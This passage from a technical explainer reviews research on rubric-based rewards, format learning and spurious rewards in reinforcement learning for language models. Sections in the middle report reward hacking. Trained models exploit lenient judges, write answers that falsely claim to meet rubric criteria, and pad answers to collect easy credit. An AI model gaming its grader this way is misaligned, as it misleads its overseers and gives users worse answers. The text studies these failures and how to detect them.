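*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write the criteria. For each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, GPT-4o or o3-mini turned a reference answer into a rubric, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. Each criterion's label set its weight: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per question and GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

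"Rubrics as Rewards" tested two ways of using a rubric. In one, the judge marked each criterion and software computed the weighted sum. In the other, which worked better overall, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the response a single score from 1 to 10. Compared with scoring from 1 to 10 without a rubric, this second method produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

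A separate experiment shows where the improvement came from. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| What the judge saw, besides the prompt and response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

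Using a reference answer alone raised the score by about eight points, as did using a rubric that a model wrote without the reference answer. Turning the reference answer into criteria added another four points. The model-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians', which makes the method practical for large training sets. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each question, as the ticket example suggests.

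GPT-4o-mini also graded the final models, so part of the HealthBench gain may come from learning what that judge rewards. The GPQA result is less open to this concern because the test has answer keys.

### A sum, an overall score or learned preferences

A judge that gives one overall score can take account of things that no criterion covers. Even when given the ticket rubric, it could score summary B 3 out of 10 for giving the agent no useful information. But nobody can see how it arrived at the 3. If each criterion is marked separately, the company can see which one a summary failed and change that criterion's weight.

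A reward model trained on preferences doesn't need criteria. Support agents comparing A and B would choose A, and the reward model could learn to score specific summaries higher without anyone explaining why. But it needs many such comparisons, and Gunjal and colleagues note that these models tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting. They didn't train a policy on a preference-based reward model, so their results don't show which approach works better.

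A company can also combine sources of reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which combining program-checked rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions worked better than using either alone. For the tickets, code could check the JSON and the category, and the judge's score for the summary could count only when both are right.

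### Rubric designs in the medical study

The heart-health study by Ahmadi and colleagues, whose pass/fail reward was almost always zero, also computed seven rewards with partial credit for the same 6,000 answers. The researchers trained models on three of these, and on both versions of the reward from *Rubrics as Rewards*. Accuracy is on 500 held-out HealthBench prompts about the heart:

| Reward | Rewards above zero | Standard deviation | Accuracy after training |
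|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 62.2% | 4.22 | not trained |
| Exponential | 62.2% | 2.79 | not trained |
| Linear above a threshold | 10.0% | 2.25 | not trained |
| Negative penalty | 34.0% | 3.42 | not trained |
| Hybrid | 62.2% | 3.25 | 49.8% |
| Complexity-aware | 62.2% | 6.26 | 50.2% |
| Neural | 100% | 4.14 | no significant gain |
| *Rubrics as Rewards*, weighted sum | | | 39.6% |
| *Rubrics as Rewards*, overall score | | | 41.2% |
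| Before reinforcement learning | | | 36.2% |

The two best rewards start from s, the share of the positive points that an answer earns, and ρ, the share of the penalty points that it incurs. With n criteria in the rubric, they are:

hybrid = max(0, 15s − 4.5ρ) + 5 if the answer is perfect

complexity-aware = 20 × max(0, s − 0.5ρ)^1.2 × (1 + 0.2 × log(1 + n) / log 26)

Ahmadi and colleagues argue that useful rewards should often be above zero and vary widely. Their table is poor evidence for this, because the neural reward was never zero and varied more than the hybrid one, yet training on it didn't significantly improve accuracy. The table's standard deviations also are calculated across all 6,000 answers, whereas GRPO uses only the differences among the six answers to each question.

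For the same reason, the bonus for long rubrics can't have strengthened learning from questions with many criteria, which is what the researchers designed it to do. The bonus is the last factor in the complexity-aware reward, and it cancels out because n is the same for all six answers to a question.

That leaves the ten-point gap between the hybrid reward and the weighted sum from *Rubrics as Rewards* hard to explain. Hardly any answers were perfect, so the hybrid reward is also close to a weighted sum, with different weights and penalties. Answer length may have contributed, since longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion, and the models trained on the two best rewards took nearly 10 seconds per answer, compared with about 6 for the others. Some of the gap may also be due to chance, because only one model was trained per reward.

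GPT-OSS-120B was the judge in both training and evaluation. A clinician co-author also rated 56 answers from the complexity-aware model. She found 34 clinically acceptable, but judged that 8 carried a risk of serious or life-threatening harm if someone acted on them. She didn't rate answers from the model as it was before reinforcement learning, so her ratings don't show whether the training improved the answers.

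### Larger gains in 2026

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the rubric first for teaching and then for scoring. A larger model is given the rubric and predicts the next token at each position in the smaller model's own responses. The smaller model, which is never given the rubric, learns to match those predictions, so it has a target for every token. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a rubric reward follows.

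*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* keeps the training algorithm but changes how the criteria combine. A model sorts the criteria in each checklist into two to five groups, and a response earns a group's points only if it meets all the criteria in that group.

| Study | Model | Training judge | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | HealthBench, 1,000 prompts | 35.9%, up from 23.9% with no rubric |
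| Ahmadi and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-120B | HealthBench, 500 heart prompts | 50.2%, up from 36.2% before reinforcement learning |
| *OPD Before RL* | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-32B | HealthBench, 500 prompts | 67.3%, up from 58.3% with reinforcement learning alone |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Qwen3-8B | Doubao-mini | average of seven benchmarks | 52.2%, up from 44.0% before training and 50.4% with an ordinary rubric sum |

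The studies used different prompts and different judges for the final grading, so only the differences within a row mean much.

### When the judge is wrong

A rising score from the training judge can hide a decline in quality. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs 20 times as much, grade the model's answers to difficult HealthBench questions. Both scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Stricter grading by Claude would explain lower scores throughout, but not scores that fell while the other judge's rose.

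In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) traced reward hacking to individual criteria. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training judge had just started to mark as met and measured the share that a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. These panel models agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

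The researchers sorted 53,447 of these false credits into three kinds of about equal size. Suppose a ticket criterion is "Says that the customer paid an invoice twice and wants one payment back":

- The judge accepts part of a criterion as the whole, for example "Customer paid the March invoice twice."
- The judge fills in something that the response leaves out, for example the double payment in "Customer wants one of the March payments back."
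- The judge accepts something related but different, for example "Customer received the March invoice twice."

Splitting compound criteria would help only with the first kind, which made up 36% of the cases.

A stronger judge helped a good deal. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the share of new credits that the panel rejected stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise. The model's HealthBench score reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended, while the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain. The judges had differed less before training, when GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria for the untrained model's medical answers and GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83%. Training widens this gap because it makes responses that benefit from the judge's mistakes more common.

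Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without a stronger judge. They put the rubric in the model's own prompt, sampled answers, and measured how likely the model would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood tracked the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of when they did.

### Answers that praise themselves

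Some judges believe an answer's claims about its own quality. In *OPD Before RL*, a model trained by supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning was given a science question that asked for a derivation. It described the steps a derivation would contain and stated that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. The judge gave it full marks. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of this model's answers for such language. When the same judge regraded the flagged answers with an instruction to ignore such claims, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The score of the model that had first learned from the larger model's token predictions barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889.

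For the final comparison, the researchers required the judge to quote the text that met each content criterion, and software checked that the quotation was in the answer. This is an easy safeguard against unsupported claims, though a real quotation can still fail to meet the criterion. A ticket judge could quote "a billing problem with an invoice" from summary B and satisfy the literal wording of the rubric.

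To see how such habits develop, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately rewarded them in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B on a normal judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response had one particular feature: certain words, a certain layout, phrases of blessing, or self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. The exploitation started earlier when the feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones, because training for quality then made the feature more common too.

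Rewarding self-praise did the most damage. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. The researchers chose the features and the size of the bonus, so these runs don't show how common such biases are in ordinary judges.

### When the judge is right but the rubric is incomplete

Better judging can't fix a rubric that leaves something out. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it graded with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it graded without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

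The rubric weights rewarded this trade. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and the share the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. Criteria about being correct or leaving something out carried 8.6%, and the share met fell slightly. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than to list all the ways an answer could go wrong.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar pattern with Qwen3-4B. During training on medical rubrics, the model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria, which test whether an answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

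The researchers could predict this from the reward alone by editing the untrained model's answers and checking how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A weighted sum lets a model make up for a missed decision with easy extras, much as summary B makes up for its lack of content by mentioning urgency.

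Long answers were more a symptom than the cause, since cutting them by 42% raised the score on the physicians' criteria only from 26.0 to 27.1. Grouping the same criteria without rewording them raised it to 34.9, and having the judge give one overall score for the whole list raised it to 36.7. The full method, which also rewrites each group and adds a condition that voids it, reached 36.8. All of these scores are well below the untrained model's 54.1. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers from the same dataset did best, at 66.3. The damage also depends on the task. In creative and other writing, the ordinary rubric sum improved quality by 16 points on a comparable measure.

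There is only weak evidence that adding negative criteria helps cover what a rubric leaves out. Gunjal and colleagues got 37.2% on HealthBench both with and without their pitfall criteria, perhaps because a model that writes a rubric in advance can't easily predict which mistakes another model will make. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, removing the voiding conditions lowered the score from 36.8 to 34.5, a difference within the variation between runs.

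Revising the rubric during training could address this, since new criteria can target habits as they appear. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this but didn't test it. Yang and colleagues tested a simpler change, ignoring a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, with the same ones ignored for every response in a group, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion raises the reward only some of the time. Dropping half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score for the 8-billion-parameter model over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses in a group did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, scoring 27.0% on the medical questions.

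Dropping criteria mostly slowed the decline and hardly changed the best score that a run reached. On science questions, the model trained on the full rubric peaked at 67.5%, ten points above the later average with dropped criteria. A developer who could run a stronger judge every 20 steps would have gained more by stopping training at that peak than by dropping criteria.

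## Why format is learned before content

During reinforcement learning, a model usually masters the format of a response before its content. The share of responses in the required format rises quickly at the start of training and levels off while the share of correct responses is still rising. At that point, the ticket model would write valid JSON nearly every time but still put many emails in the wrong category. Correctness may also rise during the early phase.

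### Evidence from training runs

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single algebra problem, with a binary reward for the right answer. The prompt asked for the final answer in a box, a typesetting command that software can easily find. They tested the model on MATH-500 at several points in training:

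| Training step | Answers in a box | Accuracy | Accuracy among boxed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6% | 36.0% | 60% |
| 20 | 83.6% | 53.8% | 64% |
| 60 | 97.4% | 69.8% | 72% |
| 500 | 96.6% | 70.4% | 73% |
| 1,300 | 96.6% | 72.2% | 75% |
| 1,860 | 94.2% | 74.0% | 79% |

The last column is accuracy divided by the share of boxed answers, which assumes that the checker never accepts an unboxed answer. The share of boxed answers levelled off by step 60, and accuracy kept rising for another 1,800 steps. But 34 of the 38 points of improvement came by step 60, so the two phases overlap a good deal. The model also improved at the content throughout.

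Another way to study the early phase is to reward format alone and measure how much accuracy rises. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, using GRPO with eight rollouts per problem. Their format-only reward gave 1 to any boxed answer containing valid mathematics, so a wrong number received the full reward and "x +* 2" received nothing. For about the first 15 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on test problems rose as much with this reward as with a reward for correct answers. After that, the format-only run improved almost no further, even after 100 steps.

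The final scores, averaged over three mathematics tests, vary by model:

| Model | Before training | Format-only reward | Correctness reward | Share of the gain from format alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.1 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 53.0 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 101% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with extra mathematics training | 18.7 | 30.4 | 38.7 | 59% |
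| Mistral-7B, mathematics version | 23.6 | 27.7 | 32.9 | 44% |

The gaps are wider for Llama and Mistral. More than half of Llama's gap comes from four AIME problems. Mistral's gap is more convincing because it appears across the 500 problems of MATH-500, where the format-only reward raised accuracy from 51.4% to 52.0% and the correctness reward raised it to 61.8%.

Xin and colleagues use their headline figure of 85% for two different claims. In the introduction, they write that over 85% of the total improvement occurs within about 15 steps. In the results, they attribute about 85% of the improvement in that early phase to format. The first claim could be true even if none of the early improvement came from format.

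Wang and colleagues also ran format-only training, giving a reward of 1 for any answer that the checker could parse. On a set of 1,209 problems, this raised MATH-500 accuracy from 36.0% to 65.0%, compared with 73.6% for a correctness reward. The average over six tests rose from 17.6% to 28.7%, compared with 35.9% for the correctness reward. Format alone therefore produced 77% of the correctness reward's gain on MATH-500 and 61% of its average gain.

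"Format" in these experiments probably includes finishing the response. About 40% of the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses on MATH-500 ended in repetition, compared with about 2% for a small Llama model. The researchers also used a judge model to find correct answers anywhere in each response, boxed or not. The judge scored the untrained model at 35.8%, almost the same as the checker's 36.0%, so the checker was missing few correct answers for lack of a box. Training must have made the model produce correct answers that it previously didn't reach, and stopping the repetition is a likely reason.

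The same order appears in agents. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) trained models to do household tasks in a text-based world and to shop on a simulated website. The share of valid actions, meaning commands the environment could parse and execute, rose sharply in the first training steps and soon levelled off. They attribute this to models learning a good deal about chores and shopping in pretraining but little about the syntax of these commands.

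### Format times content

Li and colleagues turn this explanation into a lemma. It assumes the product reward, which pays only when format and content are both right. Let f be the share of responses with the right format and c the share with the right content. If the two are independent, the average reward is J = f × c, and the product rule gives:

∇J = c × ∇f + f × ∇c

Progress on format therefore counts in proportion to the current content rate, and progress on content in proportion to the current format rate. At the start, the ticket model's weights are 0.40 for format and 0.05 for content, so fixing the format of a random response produces a usable ticket 40% of the time, while fixing the content does so only 5% of the time. By the lemma, improvements in format dominate the updates when c is greater than f. The proof doesn't require format and content to be independent, because it uses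 the rate of right format among responses with right content and the rate of right content among responses with right format.

But the weights alone don't establish this, because the update also depends on ∇f and ∇c. Suppose each rate is a logistic function of its own parameter, f = 1 / (1 + e^−a) and c = 1 / (1 + e^−b). The slope of a logistic function is the rate times one minus the rate, so the gradients at the start are:

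format: 0.40 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.019

content: 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.012

The format gradient is still larger, but by a factor of 1.6 instead of 8. Both gradients contain the factor f × c, so their ratio is (1 − f) / (1 − c), the ratio of the two failure rates. When content is correct 40% of the time, this ratio can't exceed 1 / 0.60 = 1.67, however rare valid JSON is.

If format were at 95% and content still at 40%, the gradients would be:

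format: 0.40 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.019

content: 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.228

Training would then push 12 times as hard on content as on format. Some training schedules take advantage of this shift from format to content by changing the reward once the model follows the format reliably.

However, the ticket model would never reach that point if both parameters learned at the same speed. When both follow their gradients from the starting rates, content reaches 75% by the time format reaches 50%, and format never overtakes it. A logistic curve is nearly flat at 5%, so even a larger change in the format parameter barely moves the format rate at first. The lemma's weighting helps format catch up, but in this model it can't make format level off first.

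### Why format is easier to change

The lemma leaves out how easily the model can change each skill. Valid JSON depends on relatively few choices, because once the model has written the opening brace, it will probably continue in the JSON it saw so often in pretraining. The opening brace is also correct for every email, so successful tickets about invoices, deliveries and passwords all make it more likely, and their effects add up across the batch. The word "billing", however, should become more likely for some emails and less likely for others, and the model has to learn which.

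If the simple model's format parameter learns ten times as fast as its content parameter, format reaches 95% when content is at 67%, which is much closer to the observed order. The factor of ten is only an illustration, but there is evidence that format barely depends on the problem. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, format-only training on a single problem gave 65.4% on MATH-500, about the same as training on 1,209 problems.

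Ease of learning also explains cases that the lemma doesn't cover. The lemma applies only when the model is better at content than at format, and the Qwen models were better at format before training. The 1.5-billion-parameter model boxed 59.6% of its answers but got about 36% right. In a separate test by Xin and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter model used a valid format 87.3% of the time and was right 61.7% of the time. Format still levelled off before correctness in the run that recorded both rates over time.

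If the designer adds the two rewards instead of multiplying them, the weights disappear. In the logistic model, the initial gradients would then be 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for format and 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 for content, so content would have the larger gradient. Easy components can still be learned first under a sum, as the length reward was in the GDPO experiments.

### When the order doesn't hold

A model that has already learned the format has no early format phase. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Segmentation before Answering*, trained a model to answer questions about images by first cutting out the relevant region. Supervised fine-tuning first taught it the tags and the order of the steps. During reinforcement learning, the format reward was then high from the beginning, while the accuracy reward rose from about 0.35 to over 0.55. Li and colleagues similarly found that training on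 example agent trajectories beforehand shortened or nearly eliminated the format phase.

Some models never learn the format. The Llama 3.2 models in Li and colleagues' study couldn't produce valid trajectories at any point during reinforcement learning, so the researchers gave them examples first. In the logistic model, both gradients are zero when f is zero, so being good at the content doesn't help. A reward can also give too little incentive for format, as with the GDPO comparison model, which ended at 0% correct format while its tool calls improved.

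A model can also become less reliable at producing a format it has already learned. Li and colleagues tracked the average log-probability of valid trajectories and found that it often declined later in training. They argue that successful and failed trajectories become so similar that lowering the probability of the failures also lowers the probability of the successes. Two JSON tickets that differ only in the category would have this problem, because most of their tokens are the same. In the worst case, the reward of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the shopping task collapsed to zero.

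### Accuracy gains that come from format

A checker can only credit an answer it can parse, so learning the format raises measured accuracy. If the ticket model goes from 5% to 95% valid JSON and its content accuracy stays at 40%, the share of usable tickets rises from 2% to 0.95 × 0.40 = 38%. The company benefits from all of this improvement. But the model is no better at telling a billing problem from a delivery problem, so reporting a nineteenfold rise in "accuracy" would be misleading.

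The size of such a gain depends on how researchers test the untrained model. When Xin and colleagues always took the most likely next token, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.8% on MATH-500 before training and about 73% after format-only training. When they sampled tokens with some randomness, it scored 61.7% before and 70.1% after. The apparent gain fell from about 22 points to 8, mostly because the untrained model did better. Always taking the most likely token may have hurt its score by making repetition worse.

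Chandak, Goel and Prabhu looked for this problem in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including Wang and colleagues' one-example study. They compared the scores reported for untrained models with official figures and standardised evaluations, and found that most of the papers had significantly underreported the untrained models' scores. In quite a few cases, the trained model's reported score was lower than the untrained model's score under a proper evaluation. However, they relied on published figures and didn't retest the trained models under the better settings, which might have raised the trained models' scores too. Xin and colleagues' results suggest that better test conditions shrink the gain from training without eliminating it, at least for that model. With random sampling, training on correct answers still raised accuracy by 12 points.

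### Rewards that have nothing to do with the answer

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when rewards were based on the correct answers. An earlier version of the abstract, quoted by Chandak and colleagues, also reported gains of 24.6 points from rewarding incorrect answers and 16.4 points from rewarding format.

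Format may explain part of the result for incorrect answers. A response can match a wrong reference answer only if the checker can read it, so wrong reference answers still favour readable responses. Wang and colleagues got a similar result when they replaced 90% of the reference answers with wrong ones. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 67.8% on MATH-500, only slightly above the 65.0% from format alone.

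Random rewards need another explanation, because they don't favour any response over another. Shao and colleagues trace the effect to the clip in GRPO. With random rewards, upward and downward pushes on a token cancel on average as long as its probability stays within the clip's limits. If the probability falls below the lower limit, the downward pushes stop and the upward ones bring it back. The reverse happens above the upper limit. But a token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02, which it cannot reach. Only the upward correction can operate, so tokens that are already likely tend to become more likely.

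Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same tendency in a much simpler setting, with only two actions that had equal average rewards. GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start. REINFORCE, the standard policy gradient method, didn't show this bias.

Whether this helps depends on the model's existing habits. Qwen2.5-Math models often write Python code in their reasoning, although they can't run it. With spurious rewards, the share of responses with code rose from 65% to over 90%. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 often gained nothing from the same rewards. Shao and colleagues advise testing training methods on more than one family of models.

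Later work disputes what the random rewards amplify. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is mainly memorised answers. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none and answered 2% correctly, so it had very probably seen many of the MATH-500 problems in pretraining.

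To test Qwen on problems it couldn't have memorised, the researchers generated random arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Rewards based on the correct answers led to steady improvement. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, which the researchers attribute to learning the format. These gains gradually disappeared on the longer problems. Giving right answers a reward of 0 and wrong answers a reward of 1 quickly ruined the model's performance.

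This is strong evidence that Qwen's results on MATH-500 are unreliable, but it doesn't fully explain the effect of random rewards. Random arithmetic problems are new to the model, but they also differ from competition mathematics in other ways. If random rewards mainly amplify useful habits, they might fail on arithmetic because the model has no useful habits there to amplify. Wu and colleagues also found that much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500 only brought it up to the score it already had without the chat template, the standard text that marks the turns of a conversation. That part of the gain looks like adaptation to the test format.

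*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also favours memorisation as the explanation and identifies particular network layers as responsible. It counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but a model could also start getting a question right because it had learned to finish its response. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) puts more emphasis on randomness, arguing that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how spread out the model's choices are, without giving it useful information about the answers.

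Memorisation can't account for all the gains from rewarding format. Xin and colleagues tested their models on three sets of problems that Qwen showed little or no sign of having memorised. Format-only training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 5.2% to 14.6%, compared with 16.3% for training on correct answers. These gains don't seem to depend on the clip's bias either, because the researchers made only one update per batch. When they switched the clip off in a run that rewarded format and moderate length, the model still averaged 55.0%, compared with 56.8% with the clip on.

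### How to separate the two kinds of gain

The easiest check is to test the untrained model with its recommended sampling settings, with and without the chat template, and with a worked example in the prompt. When Wang and colleagues put their single training problem and a solution in the prompt, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 51.0% to 75.4% without any training. Reinforcement learning on the same problem brought it to 79.2%, so only about 4 of the 28 points required training. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the prompt raised accuracy from 36.0% to 59.0% and training raised it to 72.8%, so about 14 of the 37 points required training.

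Logging format and accuracy separately also helps. In Xin and colleagues' test with random sampling, accuracy divided by the share of valid formats was 71% before training, 73% after format-only training and 78% after training on correct answers. Most of the improvement in content came from the correctness reward, although the two trained models' overall scores were only four points apart. The calculation is approximate because the answers that become readable during training may come from harder problems than the rest.

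A second grader that ignores the required format can check whether the right answer appears anywhere in the response. For the tickets, a judge could read the category and urgency from prose as well as from JSON. If the judge's score stays at 40% while the share of usable tickets rises, the model has learned only the format. But if the untrained model often fails to finish, as Qwen did, this score will also rise when the model learns to stop repeating itself.

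A format-only training run gives a more direct comparison, because any gain from the full reward beyond that run must come from something other than the format reward. This works best on new problems and with several model families. Results can differ widely between families, as rewarding correct answers added almost nothing to a format reward for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model but accounted for more than half of the gain for Mistral.

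## Staged learning: changing the reward or the tasks during training

Since models tend to master format before content, a developer could reward format first and change the reward once the model has learned it. This is one form of staged learning, in which the reward, its weights or the tasks change on a schedule. Four different practices go by that name:

| What changes | Obstacle it removes | What it can break |
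|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning comes first | The model almost never produces a response that can score | The model may copy habits that later training doesn't undo |
| Easier tasks come first | Every attempt at the real task fails | The model may learn a shortcut that works only on easy tasks |
| Reward weights shift | An easy component and a hard one compete for influence | The early weights may favour the wrong behaviour |
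| A component joins late | The component does harm while the model is weak, or invites reward hacking if it lasts too long | The new component may erode earlier skills |

Supervised fine-tuning and easier tasks make the model more likely to earn reward under the same reward function. Reweighting the reward's components or adding new ones late in training changes the function.

### Easier tasks when every attempt fails

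*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) studies a task that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never solved. The prompt lists the connections in a star-shaped graph, and the model has to write the path from the centre to a given tip. The hard version has ten branches of ten nodes each. The reward is 1 for a correct path and 0 otherwise.

Four methods ended with a success rate of zero:

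- Dr. GRPO, the variant without division by the standard deviation, served as the ordinary baseline.
- VinePPO scores each reasoning step by sampling continuations from before and after it and comparing their success rates.
- Progress rewards do the same with continuations from a different model, the prover.
- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning encourages varied responses by aiming for at least one success among several attempts.

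VinePPO failed because every step scores 0 − 0 = 0 if no continuation ever succeeds. Prakash and Buvanesh then computed the progress rewards using provers that could solve the hard graphs 65% and 85% of the time. At least half of the steps now had nonzero advantages, but the model often ended up repeating characters or words. The researchers suspect that the provers were too unlike the model being trained. All four methods worked on small graphs that the model could already solve about 20% of the time. None of them gave credit for a partly correct path, so the study doesn't rule out that remedy.

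Adding easier graphs did work. A model trained with Dr. GRPO on an equal mix of hard graphs and easier ones, which had five branches of five nodes, solved about 85% of the hard graphs. Training on the easier graphs alone produced a model that solved about 65% of the hard ones.

Mixing in other easy graphs didn't help. With two branches of five nodes, the model often explored two branches and then committed to an answer. With five branches of two nodes, it solved the easy graphs by looking up a connection in the list and showed no sign of backtracking on the hard ones. In both cases the average reward levelled off near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the graphs and none of the hard half. A ticket model could similarly learn from easy emails to look for the word "invoice", which wouldn't help with a customer who never uses it.

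It is hard to predict which easy tasks will teach something useful, but a mix of all four kinds of graph also worked. The evidence comes from one small model on one artificial task, and the method still requires the model to solve the easy problems some of the time.

### Moving to harder problems as the model improves

When a model already solves some problems, a curriculum can keep the difficulty matched to its ability. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with eight responses per problem. Their schedule moves through five overlapping bands of difficulty. At first, only problems the model solves 5 to 7 times out of 8 affect the weights, then those it solves 4 to 6 times, and so on down to 1 to 3 times.

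The rule for leaving a band is a useful model for other schedules. The researchers set aside 128 problems per band and tested the model on them every 50 updates. If two tests in a row failed to beat the best score by more than 1.07 points, their estimate of the noise, training moved to the next band from the best checkpoint. Averages over three seeds were:

| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 64.44% |
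| Easy-to-hard order, fixed before training | 65.22% |
| Only problems solved 3 to 5 times out of 8 | 64.49% |
| Staged, best checkpoint in the fourth band | 65.91% |
| Staged, after 100 more updates in the fifth band | 64.05% |

The gain over ordinary GRPO is about 19 of the 1,319 test problems. The comparison is conservative in one way, because the first three rows use each run's best test score, while the staged checkpoint was selected using the set-aside problems. But under the leaving rule the model moves on to the fifth band, and it is clear only in hindsight that it should have stopped at the fourth. In the run described in most detail, accuracy on the fifth band's set-aside problems fell from 52% to 45%, so a developer could have spotted the decline without the test set.

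Problem difficulty changes a lot during training. Of 270 problems that started in the medium band, only 56 were still there at the end of an ordinary run. But using an order fixed before training came within 0.7 points of the staged result, so updating the difficulty estimates may help little.

### Shifting weight from format to correctness

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, tried rewarding format first and correctness later, with models that call software tools. The format score is 1 if all the required fields appear in the right order and 0 otherwise. The correctness score compares the model's calls with reference calls. It gives up to 1 point for overlap in tool names, up to 1 point per call for overlap in parameter names, and 1 point for each exactly right parameter value. The points are then rescaled:

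correctness = 6 × points / maximum points − 3

A call to a weather tool with a city and a date can earn at most 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points. If only the date is wrong, the call earns 3 points and scores 6 × 3/4 − 3 = 1.5. Rewarding only exact matches, with no partial credit, lowered accuracy on a public function-calling benchmark by 1.6 to 9.5 percentage points, depending on the model.

With fixed weights, the correctness score had a range of 6 and the format score a range of 1. The abrupt schedule cut the correctness range to 2 for the first 30 steps, when format usually improves fastest, then restored it to 6 and halved the format range to 0.5. The gradual schedule started both scores at −2 to 2, then steadily narrowed format to −1 to 1 and widened correctness to −3 to 3. Training lasted a little over 100 steps.

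| Weights | Range of correctness divided by range of format | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 6 | 46.2% | 53.0% | 44.1% |
| Fixed, with less weight on correctness | 2 | 39.5% | 51.8% | 42.5% |
| Abrupt switch at step 30 | 2, then 12 | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.3% |
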